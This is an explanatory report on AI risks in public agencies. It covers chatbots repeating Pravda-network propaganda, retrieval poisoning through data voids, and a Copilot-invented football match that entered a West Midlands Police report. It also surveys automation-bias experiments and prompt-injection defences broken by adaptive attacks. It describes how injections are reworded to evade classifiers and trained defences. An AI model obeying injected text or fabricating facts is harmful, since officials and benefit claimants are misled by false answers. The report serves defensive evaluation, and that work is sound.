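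The two audits roughly agree on how often Pravda links appeared. They differ mainly on how often the chatbots repeated the claims, and the choice of questions probably explains much of that difference. NewsGuard tested each claim with three prompts: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. The last group made up 150 of the 450 prompts, enough to produce nearly all of the 151 false answers, but NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that neutral and leading prompts also produced misinformation. NewsGuard's report does not break down its results by type of prompt, so readers cannot work out the rate for ordinary questions.

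The audits overlap because Alyukov and colleagues adapted five of their 13 questions from NewsGuard's report. For one of the shared claims, NewsGuard asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not, but six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues asked *whether* he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type* (2025), records no links to Pravda sites in the answers. The different wording may explain this, but the chatbots may also have found the debunking in NewsGuard's report, which had been online for weeks by late April.

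The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer that repeated the claim as misinformation even if it included a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that supported the claim, and they accuse NewsGuard of mixing up repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. That criticism seems partly fair, because NewsGuard grouped cautious and confident repetition together, although it had a separate category for debunked claims, which covered 48% of the answers.

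The lower figure is also limited, because its 416 answers came from only 13 questions. Repeating the questions helps measure how consistent the chatbots were, but gives little evidence of how they would handle other subjects. Three of the 13 concerned claims that major news outlets had already widely debunked, where a chatbot should do well. Averages across products also hide large differences. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, while nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot, which would mean that almost a third of Copilot's 104 answers contained one. Only four answers in the whole study used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

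### Manipulation or missing information

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, either NewsGuard's or ones written to match specific Pravda stories. The 96 answers to questions on widely debunked claims contained none. The researchers argue that if the network had successfully manipulated the models, its sites should have turned up across all kinds of questions.

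This is reasonable evidence against the idea that the network has broadly corrupted the models through their training data. It is much weaker evidence against retrieval poisoning, because a planted page is most likely to be retrieved when few other pages cover the subject. Such a shortage, called a data void, explains why a page gets through, but someone may still have put the page there on purpose. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how false stories can exploit data voids once enough fringe sites have repeated them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody may create a void artificially.

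Their warning against exaggeration is better supported. A chatbot repeats the planted material only if a user asks a very specific question on a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards fail. The people running Kremlin campaigns also tend to overstate their influence to justify their budgets, so a huge output of articles may reflect paid work rather than influence.

### Later audits

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). Nearly one answer in five referred to Russian state-controlled outlets, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. These outlets are a much broader category than the Pravda network, and a chatbot may cite them simply to report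 what the Russian government claims.

A smaller test by the German broadcaster NDR found Pravda sites named as a source for 2 of 30 queries, according to *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz. In August 2026 NewsGuard's researchers worked with the American broadcaster NPR on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared since December 2025. In the headline of *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR says that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". It is more cautious about the AI summaries at the top of search results, some of which did worse. The chatbots' results suggest that they have improved since NewsGuard's first audit, but the questions were different, so the two results do not measure a trend.

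Nobody has reliably measured how many people receive such answers. The American Sunlight Project, the non-profit that first described the tactic, estimates in *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* that chatbots give at least 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month in the EU. It combined survey data on chatbot use with Google search trends and further assumptions about how people use chatbots, starting by treating the number of people who use them for news as a rough count of monthly visits. An error at any step would carry through to the total, so the estimate indicates only a possible scale.

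### Three kinds of assistant in a public body

None of these audits tested a government's own assistant. What they imply for one depends on who can add to the material it searches.

An assistant that searches the open web is the most exposed to planted material, because anyone can publish a page. War propaganda is a minor concern for a county benefits office, but many of the subjects it handles are data voids, with little reliable information online. Thousands of pages discuss the national minimum wage, while perhaps one explains how to appeal against a refused housing grant in that county. If that page is a scanned form that the search software reads badly, a fraudster's site offering to handle appeals for a fee could easily become the closest match. Alyukov and colleagues recommend filling data voids with reliable information. The county is the obvious publisher, and a clear page on each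 common question would give the assistant something accurate to retrieve.

Blocking known bad sites gives only limited protection. NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, and that the same stories remain available from the outlets it copies. A list of approved sites protects better because a new site stays out until someone adds it. But an approved site can contain material from elsewhere. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites across 44 language versions of Wikipedia. These links do not prove that the articles repeat false claims, but they show that approving a site anyone can edit means relying on all its editors.

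Limiting an assistant to vetted official pages prevents most outsiders from planting false material in its sources. An attacker would have to break into the website, trick an employee into publishing something, or find a page that accepts public comments. The drawback is that the assistant can no longer answer questions the office's pages do not cover. It should tell users when this happens rather than answer from the model's training.

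The third kind of assistant indexes documents that the public uploads. Caseworkers may want this so they can search thousands of letters at once. But if every upload goes into one shared index, a false letter in one claim can turn up in answers about another. An applicant could upload a fake guidance note on income limits, and the assistant might retrieve it whenever a caseworker asked about the rules.

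Access rights can prevent this by restricting each search to the current claim and the official guidance, and by keeping the two apart so that an applicant's document is never treated as a statement of the rules. They also keep one family's medical letters out of another family's case. Dishonest applicants can still submit false evidence in their own claims, which is usually where they would want it.

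### When an approved page is wrong

Vetting controls who can supply a source, but an approved source may still contain an error. Suppose the grant's income limit rises from $30,000 to $32,000 on 1 July and the county publishes a new page without removing the old one. Both pages are official and nearly identical, so the assistant may retrieve either. If it retrieves the old one, it may tell families earning $31,000 that they do not qualify, even though no one has attacked the system.

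If every page carries the dates between which its rules apply, ordinary software can exclude expired pages before the search begins. Simply preferring the newest page is riskier, because an attacker who gets into the website and edits the limit on a page will also give that page a new date, and it would then outrank accurate ones.

An assistant that collects whatever an approved web address currently contains will pick up an attacker's edits if the site is compromised. The office can instead index a stored copy that an official has approved, and require someone to approve each change. This takes staff time and delays genuine updates, so it makes most sense for pages that set eligibility rules, amounts and deadlines. It would not catch a mistake that the approving official missed.

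Citations help readers spot plainly unsuitable sources. An official who sees a link to an unfamiliar website, for example, has a reason to doubt the answer. But the cited source may not support what the assistant wrote. Alyukov and colleagues note that chatbots often cite sources that contradict their answers, and NewsGuard found Pravda articles listed even under answers that debunked them.

When an assistant is restricted to official pages, a citation is least helpful if the cited page is wrong. An official who follows the link finds the same incorrect limit on the county's own website and reasonably takes this as confirmation. To discover the error, the official would have to compare the page with an independent source, such as the regulation that sets the limit.

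## What happens when staff trust a wrong AI answer

Staff sometimes pass on an AI answer that a quick look at another source would disprove. In October 2025 a safety committee was reconsidering its decision to bar supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club, from a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, gave the committee a report that mentioned a match between Maccabi and West Ham United. That match had never taken place, and the claim came from Microsoft Copilot.

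### How an invented match entered the police case

The committee was Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), in which the council, the police and other bodies advise on safety at events. The police had at first planned to admit the away supporters. They changed their minds after a video call on 1 October with Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, and after reading official Dutch reports on the disorder there.

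Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed about 200 documents and reported to the home secretary. His *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) found the force's first briefing to the SAG, on 7 October, broadly accurate. But on 10 October the gold commander, the officer in overall charge, sent the chair a letter with several false or exaggerated statements about Amsterdam. The SAG decided against away supporters on 16 October. After heavy public criticism, it arranged to meet again on 24 October. The silver commander, who planned the operation under the gold commander, wrote a longer report for that meeting. The West Ham match first appeared in that report, with a date and a competition.

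The SAG had made its original decision eight days earlier, so the invented match cannot have caused it. The match became part of the case for keeping the ban, at a meeting that the chair described as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The Home Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, investigated the ban. Its report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), says that some of the questionable information in the letter of 10 October also came from an AI search. The MPs do not identify which statements, so it is unclear how much the search contributed to the decision of 16 October.

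### The checks that missed it

The claim was easy to check. It named two clubs and a date, 9 November 2023, and either club's results would have shown that they did not play each other.

The person who ran the search was the first who could have checked the answer. The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is examining an allegation that a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet reached a finding. The silver commander then compiled the report. The force had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating such material, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents had bypassed it and that the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. The force's most senior level still approved the report.

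The SAG's members could also have looked up the match. The Home Affairs Committee criticises them for not challenging the police evidence, although it accepts that they would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation. Their deference is understandable, because such a committee relies on each member for expertise the others lack. But it meant that every reader could assume an earlier one had checked the evidence. A statement also looks more reliable after several ranks have approved it than it did as a chatbot's answer, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that the report to the SAG gave the source of this one.

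### How the force explained the error

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, gave MPs three explanations in six weeks. On 1 December he attributed the match to "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the error came from a Google search. He also told Cooke's inspectors that nobody had used AI to prepare the report. But another interviewee told the inspectors that a Copilot search had produced the match, and called it "an AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a model makes up. Guildford then corrected his evidence in a letter to the MPs. Al-Monitor's *UK police admit mistakes over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) reports his apology, which became public on the same day as Cooke's findings.

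The MPs concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled them. Further evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff had not told him at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and the MPs had asked him specifically about AI five weeks before. They criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". In the January hearing, published as the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Guildford acknowledged that the force had not gone back to check everything its officers told the SAG, though it had since listened to the recordings.

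If the report had cited a source for each statement, the force would probably have avoided much of this. Anyone asking about the West Ham match could have seen on the first day that the claim about it came from a chatbot.

Guildford retired in January. The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* reports that the area's elected police and crime commissioner referred his conduct to the police watchdog, the IOPC. The Jewish Chronicle's *West Midlands Police pauses use of AI following Maccabi match hallucination* reports that his temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended Copilot throughout the force. In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating Guildford, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other senior officers for possible misconduct. It stressed that misconduct notices do not necessarily lead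 to disciplinary proceedings.

The inspectorate's final report followed in September. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) reports that the recommendations include stronger quality checks on any intelligence that police produce with AI. The inspectorate also wants new guidance requiring members of safety advisory groups (SAGs) to declare where they have used AI and have a person verify the output.

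### The force's other errors

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and traced only the West Ham match to AI. The MPs, who reported a month later, had seen confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also began with a Copilot query. The table gives five of the eight.

| Claim in the report | What Cooke found | Known origin |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match took place | Copilot search |
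| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave a figure of 1,200 | Guildford called it a "professional assumption"; the Dutch recalled mentioning 5,000 for a match in Paris |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan went into a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group | Not public |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report recorded an assault on one driver | Not public |
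| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Not public |

The claim about the river reversed what had happened, and the force already had official Dutch reports with the correct version. If that claim came from Copilot, accepting it despite those reports would have been automation bias. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. He thought the force had expected trouble from Maccabi supporters and overstated the evidence for it. Both biases may have contributed, because a false answer is easier to accept when it supports a conclusion the reader has already reached.

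Several of the force's faults had nothing to do with AI. The officer who spoke to the Dutch commanders disposed of his handwritten notes after turning them into an email. The force also failed to consult Birmingham's Jewish community before recommending the ban, and its public statements played down the threat to Maccabi supporters from local people. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism influenced the recommendation. The report would have been unbalanced even without the invented match from Copilot.

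None of the inquiries found that anyone had attacked Copilot or the force. The case matters for security because a false output passed through every stage of review, and an attacker could use the same route. For example, a group that wants to keep a club's supporters out of a city could publish a few pages about violence at an obscure match abroad. A police analyst's AI assistant might then retrieve one of those pages, and the analyst might copy the claim into a briefing. The group can't control what happens next, but it doesn't need to if nobody checks the claim against another source. It could also choose an allegation that is harder to disprove than the existence of a match.

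### Whether officials trust a machine more than a person

One case cannot show how often people accept wrong advice, or whether they would accept it as readily from a colleague. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports the best-known experiments on the second question in public administration. The three studies, conducted in the Netherlands, had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and those in the last study were civil servants. Participants read about a decision on renewing teachers' contracts. Some received a prediction from an algorithm and others an equivalent prediction from a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it.

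In all three studies, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the human expert's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured automation bias as extra deference to the algorithm, so they found no evidence of it. Participants may still have checked the advice poorly, because someone who accepted every prediction from either source would also show no difference. For an agency worried about false summaries, how often staff accept a wrong answer matters more than whether they trust AI more than a human adviser.

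The second study also tested for "selective adherence", a tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. Participants followed a negative prediction more often when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority. Again, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference. If officials behave this way, human review will catch a smaller share of the errors that hurt negatively stereotyped groups, and an attacker could make a false claim more likely to be accepted by aiming it at people whom readers already suspect.

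The civil servants in the third study did not show selective adherence. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study had no group of civil servants from before the scandal for comparison. It is therefore reasonable to suspect selective adherence in government offices, but the evidence is mixed.

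### Accuracy with good and bad advice

Medical experiments measure the damage more directly, because researchers know the right answer to each case. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. The clinicians assessed some cases alone, some with predictions from an ordinary AI model and some with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One version leaned towards pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

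Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while the biased one lowered it by 11.3. Some clinicians also saw images marking the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. With the biased model, these images highlighted irrelevant parts of the body, which should have been a warning. But accuracy was only 2.3 points higher with the images, a difference that could be due to chance.

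*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, found that radiologists were much less accurate when given wrong suggestions. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories on a standard scale and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave participants reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

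Both experiments used predictions or categories, but Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested advice from a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave each doctor six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from ChatGPT on every case. The researchers put deliberate errors into the other group's advice on three of the six cases.

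| Experiment | No AI advice | Correct or ordinary advice | Wrong or biased advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, hospital clinicians | 73.0% | 75.9% | 61.7% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, least experienced radiologists | Not tested | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, most experienced radiologists | Not tested | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Qazi and colleagues, doctors | Not tested | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in three of six cases) |

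The 11.6-point gap understates the effect of a wrong answer because it averages over cases with sound advice and cases with false advice. If the second group did as well as the first on its three cases with sound advice, its accuracy on the three with false advice must have been about 23 points lower than the first group's.

These percentages do not apply to a benefits office. Doctors diagnosing a written case have no patient to examine and no colleague to ask, and participants in an experiment know that their answers have no consequences. Unlike the radiologists, a caseworker also has a payslip or letter that may settle the question. But the caseworker has to open it, and the experiments give little reason to expect that professional knowledge alone will prompt them to.

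### The cost of trusting too little

An office could avoid over-reliance by telling staff to ignore the AI, but it would then lose the correct advice as well. The figures from Jabbour and colleagues allow a rough estimate of where the balance lies. If a share p of cases comes with biased advice and the rest with ordinary advice, the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

2.9 × (1 − p) − 11.3 × p

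Based on that experiment's results, clinicians would be more accurate with the AI than without it as long as fewer than about one case in five came with biased advice. If the share were one in twenty, accuracy would rise by about 2.2 points overall.

An attacker can choose which cases the AI gets wrong. An agency therefore needs to measure separately how staff perform when the AI is wrong, because that performance can get worse even as their average improves.

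People also reject good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 American doctors access to GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult cases, against 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had access made little use of its better answers.

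Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found a similar pattern in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), which combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, probably because they could then tell which advice to ignore. This is a problem for agencies that use human review to make up for a strong system's weaknesses, because reviewers may become less able to recognise the cases it gets wrong as it improves at ordinary ones.

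### Why checking weakens

Errors become harder to find as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this with an experiment resembling luggage screening in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). Participants missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They stopped looking sooner when they rarely found anything, and staff who check summaries for errors probably do the same, although reading a summary differs from searching an image.

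*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), by Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it appeared to make them worse, because hurried participants moved further towards the wrong advice. Giving staff more time might therefore reduce the size of their errors more than the number.

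The form of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. Models write false sentences as fluently as true ones, so readers cannot spot errors by looking for clumsy prose. In an experiment with 308 participants, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that people relied more on an answer when it came with an explanation, whether the answer was right or wrong (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). They relied less on wrong answers when the answer gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself. A half-page summary without references gives the reader an explanation but no sources to check it against. The alert about the Parauapebas petition, by contrast, gave the judge a particular passage to examine.

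Some staff do not know that they have to check an AI system's output. British police make more than 300,000 searches a year with retrospective facial recognition, which compares an image of an unknown person with stored photographs. A match is only a lead that officers have to corroborate, and it does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national police database, about a third were wrong or unsure about this legal point, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, which draws on the inspectorate's own fieldwork, reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a match. Even conscientious officers may skip a check that they do not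 know is necessary.

### Training, warnings and sources

Training can correct that kind of misunderstanding, but nearly two-thirds of the officers in the Home Office survey could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Training may not stop people accepting a plausible falsehood, however. The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had all completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. Because both groups had the same instruction, the trial does not show how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

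Police in England and Wales now have a much shorter course. The College of Policing's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) says that the course takes around ten minutes and that staff must not use Copilot on material for the evidential process without specific approval. This rule is clearer than advice to be careful, but the use of Copilot in the West Midlands case was apparently already unauthorised. To enforce the rule, supervisors need some way to discover that a claim came from Copilot, so the inspectorate's proposal to make people declare AI use could matter more than another course.

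Warnings attached to particular answers work better than a permanent notice that AI can make mistakes, which doesn't help readers decide which answer to doubt. For *“I'm Not Sure, But...”* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and gave more correct answers. The benefit depends on the system expressing uncertainty when its answers are likely to be wrong. An attacker who controls the output can leave the phrase out, so confident answers still need checking.

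Citing sources has a similar weakness, since an attacker may have planted the page that the assistant cites. Sources would still have helped in Birmingham, where nobody had planted anything. A rule that every factual claim in a police briefing must cite a document other than a chatbot's answer would have kept the West Ham match out of the briefing, because no such document existed.

### Answering first

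Another approach is to have staff reach their own view before they see the AI's. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (2024), where participants judged the guilt of defendants in simulated cases. Wrong advice reduced accuracy when participants saw it before judging, and those who had to judge first were more accurate.

Asking staff to record a provisional answer before they see the AI's has drawbacks. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, in *Who Goes First?* (2022), asked 19 veterinary radiologists to interpret X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, so they were more likely to keep their own mistakes as well as their correct answers. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less inclined to ask a colleague for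 a second opinion.

Staff may dislike systems that make them think before accepting an AI suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several such designs, including ones that required people to make an initial decision or wait for the advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than others, so they may be less effective for the staff who most need them.

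In a benefits office, having officials assess the whole application before they see the AI's summary would use up the time the summary saves, but a narrower version might be practical. The software could ask the official to open the payslip and enter the monthly income before it displays the AI's figure, then flag any difference. This would check only the income figure, not the rest of the summary, so the office would have to choose which few facts to check this way, based on what eligibility depends on.

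### Seeded errors

Because real threats are rare, airport screening software occasionally adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether they caught it. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found experimental support for this approach in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007). Short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep finding targets when these became rare again.

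A benefits office could measure how often staff catch wrong AI summaries by mixing false ones in with the real ones. Suppose it inserts 60 over three months and staff catch 42. The estimated detection rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. That range is wide, but most offices have no estimate at all. The software must withdraw each false summary before anyone acts on it. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff will probably warn each other about the tests.

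The result also depends on which errors the office plants. If every false summary contains an impossible date of birth, staff will learn to check dates of birth. An office worried about manipulation should plant the errors an attacker would want, such as listing a missing medical assessment as complete. Even then, the 70% figure would cover only errors the office had thought of, and an attacker who learned what the planted errors looked like could use different ones.

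## How detectors and trained resistance fare against persistent attackers

Because readers miss false summaries, vendors also try to stop injections from influencing the summary. They mark outside text so that the model can recognise it, run classifiers that flag suspicious passages, and train models to put the developer's instructions ahead of any in a document. These defences often stop nearly all attacks from fixed sets of known ones, but they do much worse against adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises repeatedly to get past a particular defence.

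### Marking outside text as data

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways of marking text that were tested at Microsoft. The simplest puts a symbol before and after the document and tells the model never to obey anything between the two. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the whole text looks different from the developer's. The last method encodes the document in a format such as base64, which a capable model can read without a separate decoder.

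Hines and colleagues tested these methods on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing a variation on one simple attack that told the model to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without any marking, the attack succeeded at least half the time. Putting symbols at each end of the document roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks, so they recommend it only for the most capable models.

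They also warn that an attacker who learns which symbols mark the document can add more of them. Datamarking is harder to imitate, but it still depends on the model following an instruction about what the marks mean. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of datamarking that inserted a marker after every eight characters of an email. It worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the attacker's wording, and the researchers expected it to be less effective in some languages. A benefits office that accepts letters in a dozen languages could not assume that a result in English applied to them all.

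### Classifiers that flag injections

A classifier is a separate, usually small model that scores how closely a passage resembles an injection. Developers train it on harmless text and known attacks. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the software can remove the passage, block the document or alert someone. An alert is often enough to defeat a crude attack, as when Galileu detected the hidden text in the Parauapebas petition.

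The classifier does not change the assistant, so the assistant reads an injection that scores below the threshold exactly as it would have without a classifier. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that the classifier bases its score on wording that the attacker controls and can change while keeping the same aim.

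An attacker may not need many attempts to get past a detector. In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) rewrote 48 standard attacks by hand so that the harmful request looked like part of a plausible piece of office work, without changing the attacker's aim or the position of the text. The attacks' success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.3% against PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against another detector, TSGuard.

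### Training a model to resist

Developers can also fine-tune the assistant's model on examples in which a document contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. This changes the model's weights, so the resistance is present wherever the model runs and needs no extra software. But like marking, training only makes the model less likely to obey such instructions.

This training works better against new attacks that resemble the training examples. Attacks rewritten by Yang and colleagues succeeded 20.8% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a Meta model trained this way, up from 6.2% for the originals. Developers can add the new attacks to the training set, but attackers can then look for wording it still doesn't cover.

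### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published the best-known test of these defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team attacked twelve defences, ten designed to stop prompt injection and two designed to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model produce forbidden content.

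The team had four kinds of attacker and chose the most promising for each defence:

- a program that uses the model's weights to calculate which changes in wording would help
- a language model that the team trained by rewarding it for successful attacks
- a search program in which one model writes variations on earlier attempts, another scores them, and the best become the starting point for the next round
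- more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes

| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by its source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
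| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice, once without the user's request, and flags actions that appear both times | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a document distracts a test model from repeating a secret key | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
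| RPO | Adds a specially optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |

Most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero. MetaSecAlign reported 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated assistant tasks such as handling email, messages and travel bookings. Nasr and colleagues ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching themselves and got rates as low as 1%. The defences worked against the benchmark's attacks, but these results were almost no guide to how they would do against somebody trying to beat them.

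The human attackers did better than the search program. On a selected set of scenarios, the program succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Most individual attempts still failed. In one challenge, people attacking GPT-5 at medium reasoning succeeded with 2.3% of submissions when it had no added defence and 1.1% when MELON protected it. MELON may have made each attempt less likely to work, but people made enough attempts that some succeeded.

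PromptGuard did not show even that benefit. In its challenge, success rates were higher with the classifier than without it for five of the six model settings tested. This is probably because the people who attacked the defended version were more skilled or had better ideas by then, not because the classifier helped them. Either way, the competition provides no evidence that PromptGuard reduced the attackers' success.

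These attackers had advantages that a dishonest benefits applicant would lack. Nasr and colleagues allowed them a lot of computing power, and the search program received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. The researchers tested whether someone could break each defence, not how difficult it would be. An applicant who uploads a letter to a county website usually learns only whether the claim succeeded, weeks later. But if the county uses a commercial product, the applicant may be able to buy access to it and practise first.

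Nasr and colleagues call classifiers a "useful—but limited" component. Classifiers are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks, but the attacks in the study's tests got past combinations of classifiers as well as single ones.

### AutoDojo's cheaper attacker

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker with far fewer advantages could still defeat these defences. Their simulated attacker does not know which defence is in place and sees only whether each injection worked. A language model reviews the earlier attempts, suggests why they failed and writes a new one. It gets six rounds for each target.

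The researchers tested ten defences on five models. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard blocked all of the benchmark's fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones.

| Defence on GPT-4o-mini | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter, a model that removes injections from text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI, a classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
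| DRIFT, a system-level defence | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The 28.0% attack success rate against PIGuard is much lower than the 71% that Nasr and colleagues reached. The two teams used different models and scenarios, but the attacker's resources probably explain part of the gap, since AutoDojo's attacker had six rounds and no access to the classifier's score. A defence's attack success rate therefore depends on how it was tested. An agency that sees a rate in a sales brochure needs to know who attacked the product, what they could see and how many times they tried.

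It also needs to know how well the model resisted attacks without the defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Any product added to that model would have appeared to stop more than 99% of attacks, even if it did nothing.

The PIGuard and ProtectAI classifiers also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they removed harmless text that the assistant needed. In a benefits office, the assistant's summary could leave out a genuine doctor's letter because the letter asks the reader to do something.

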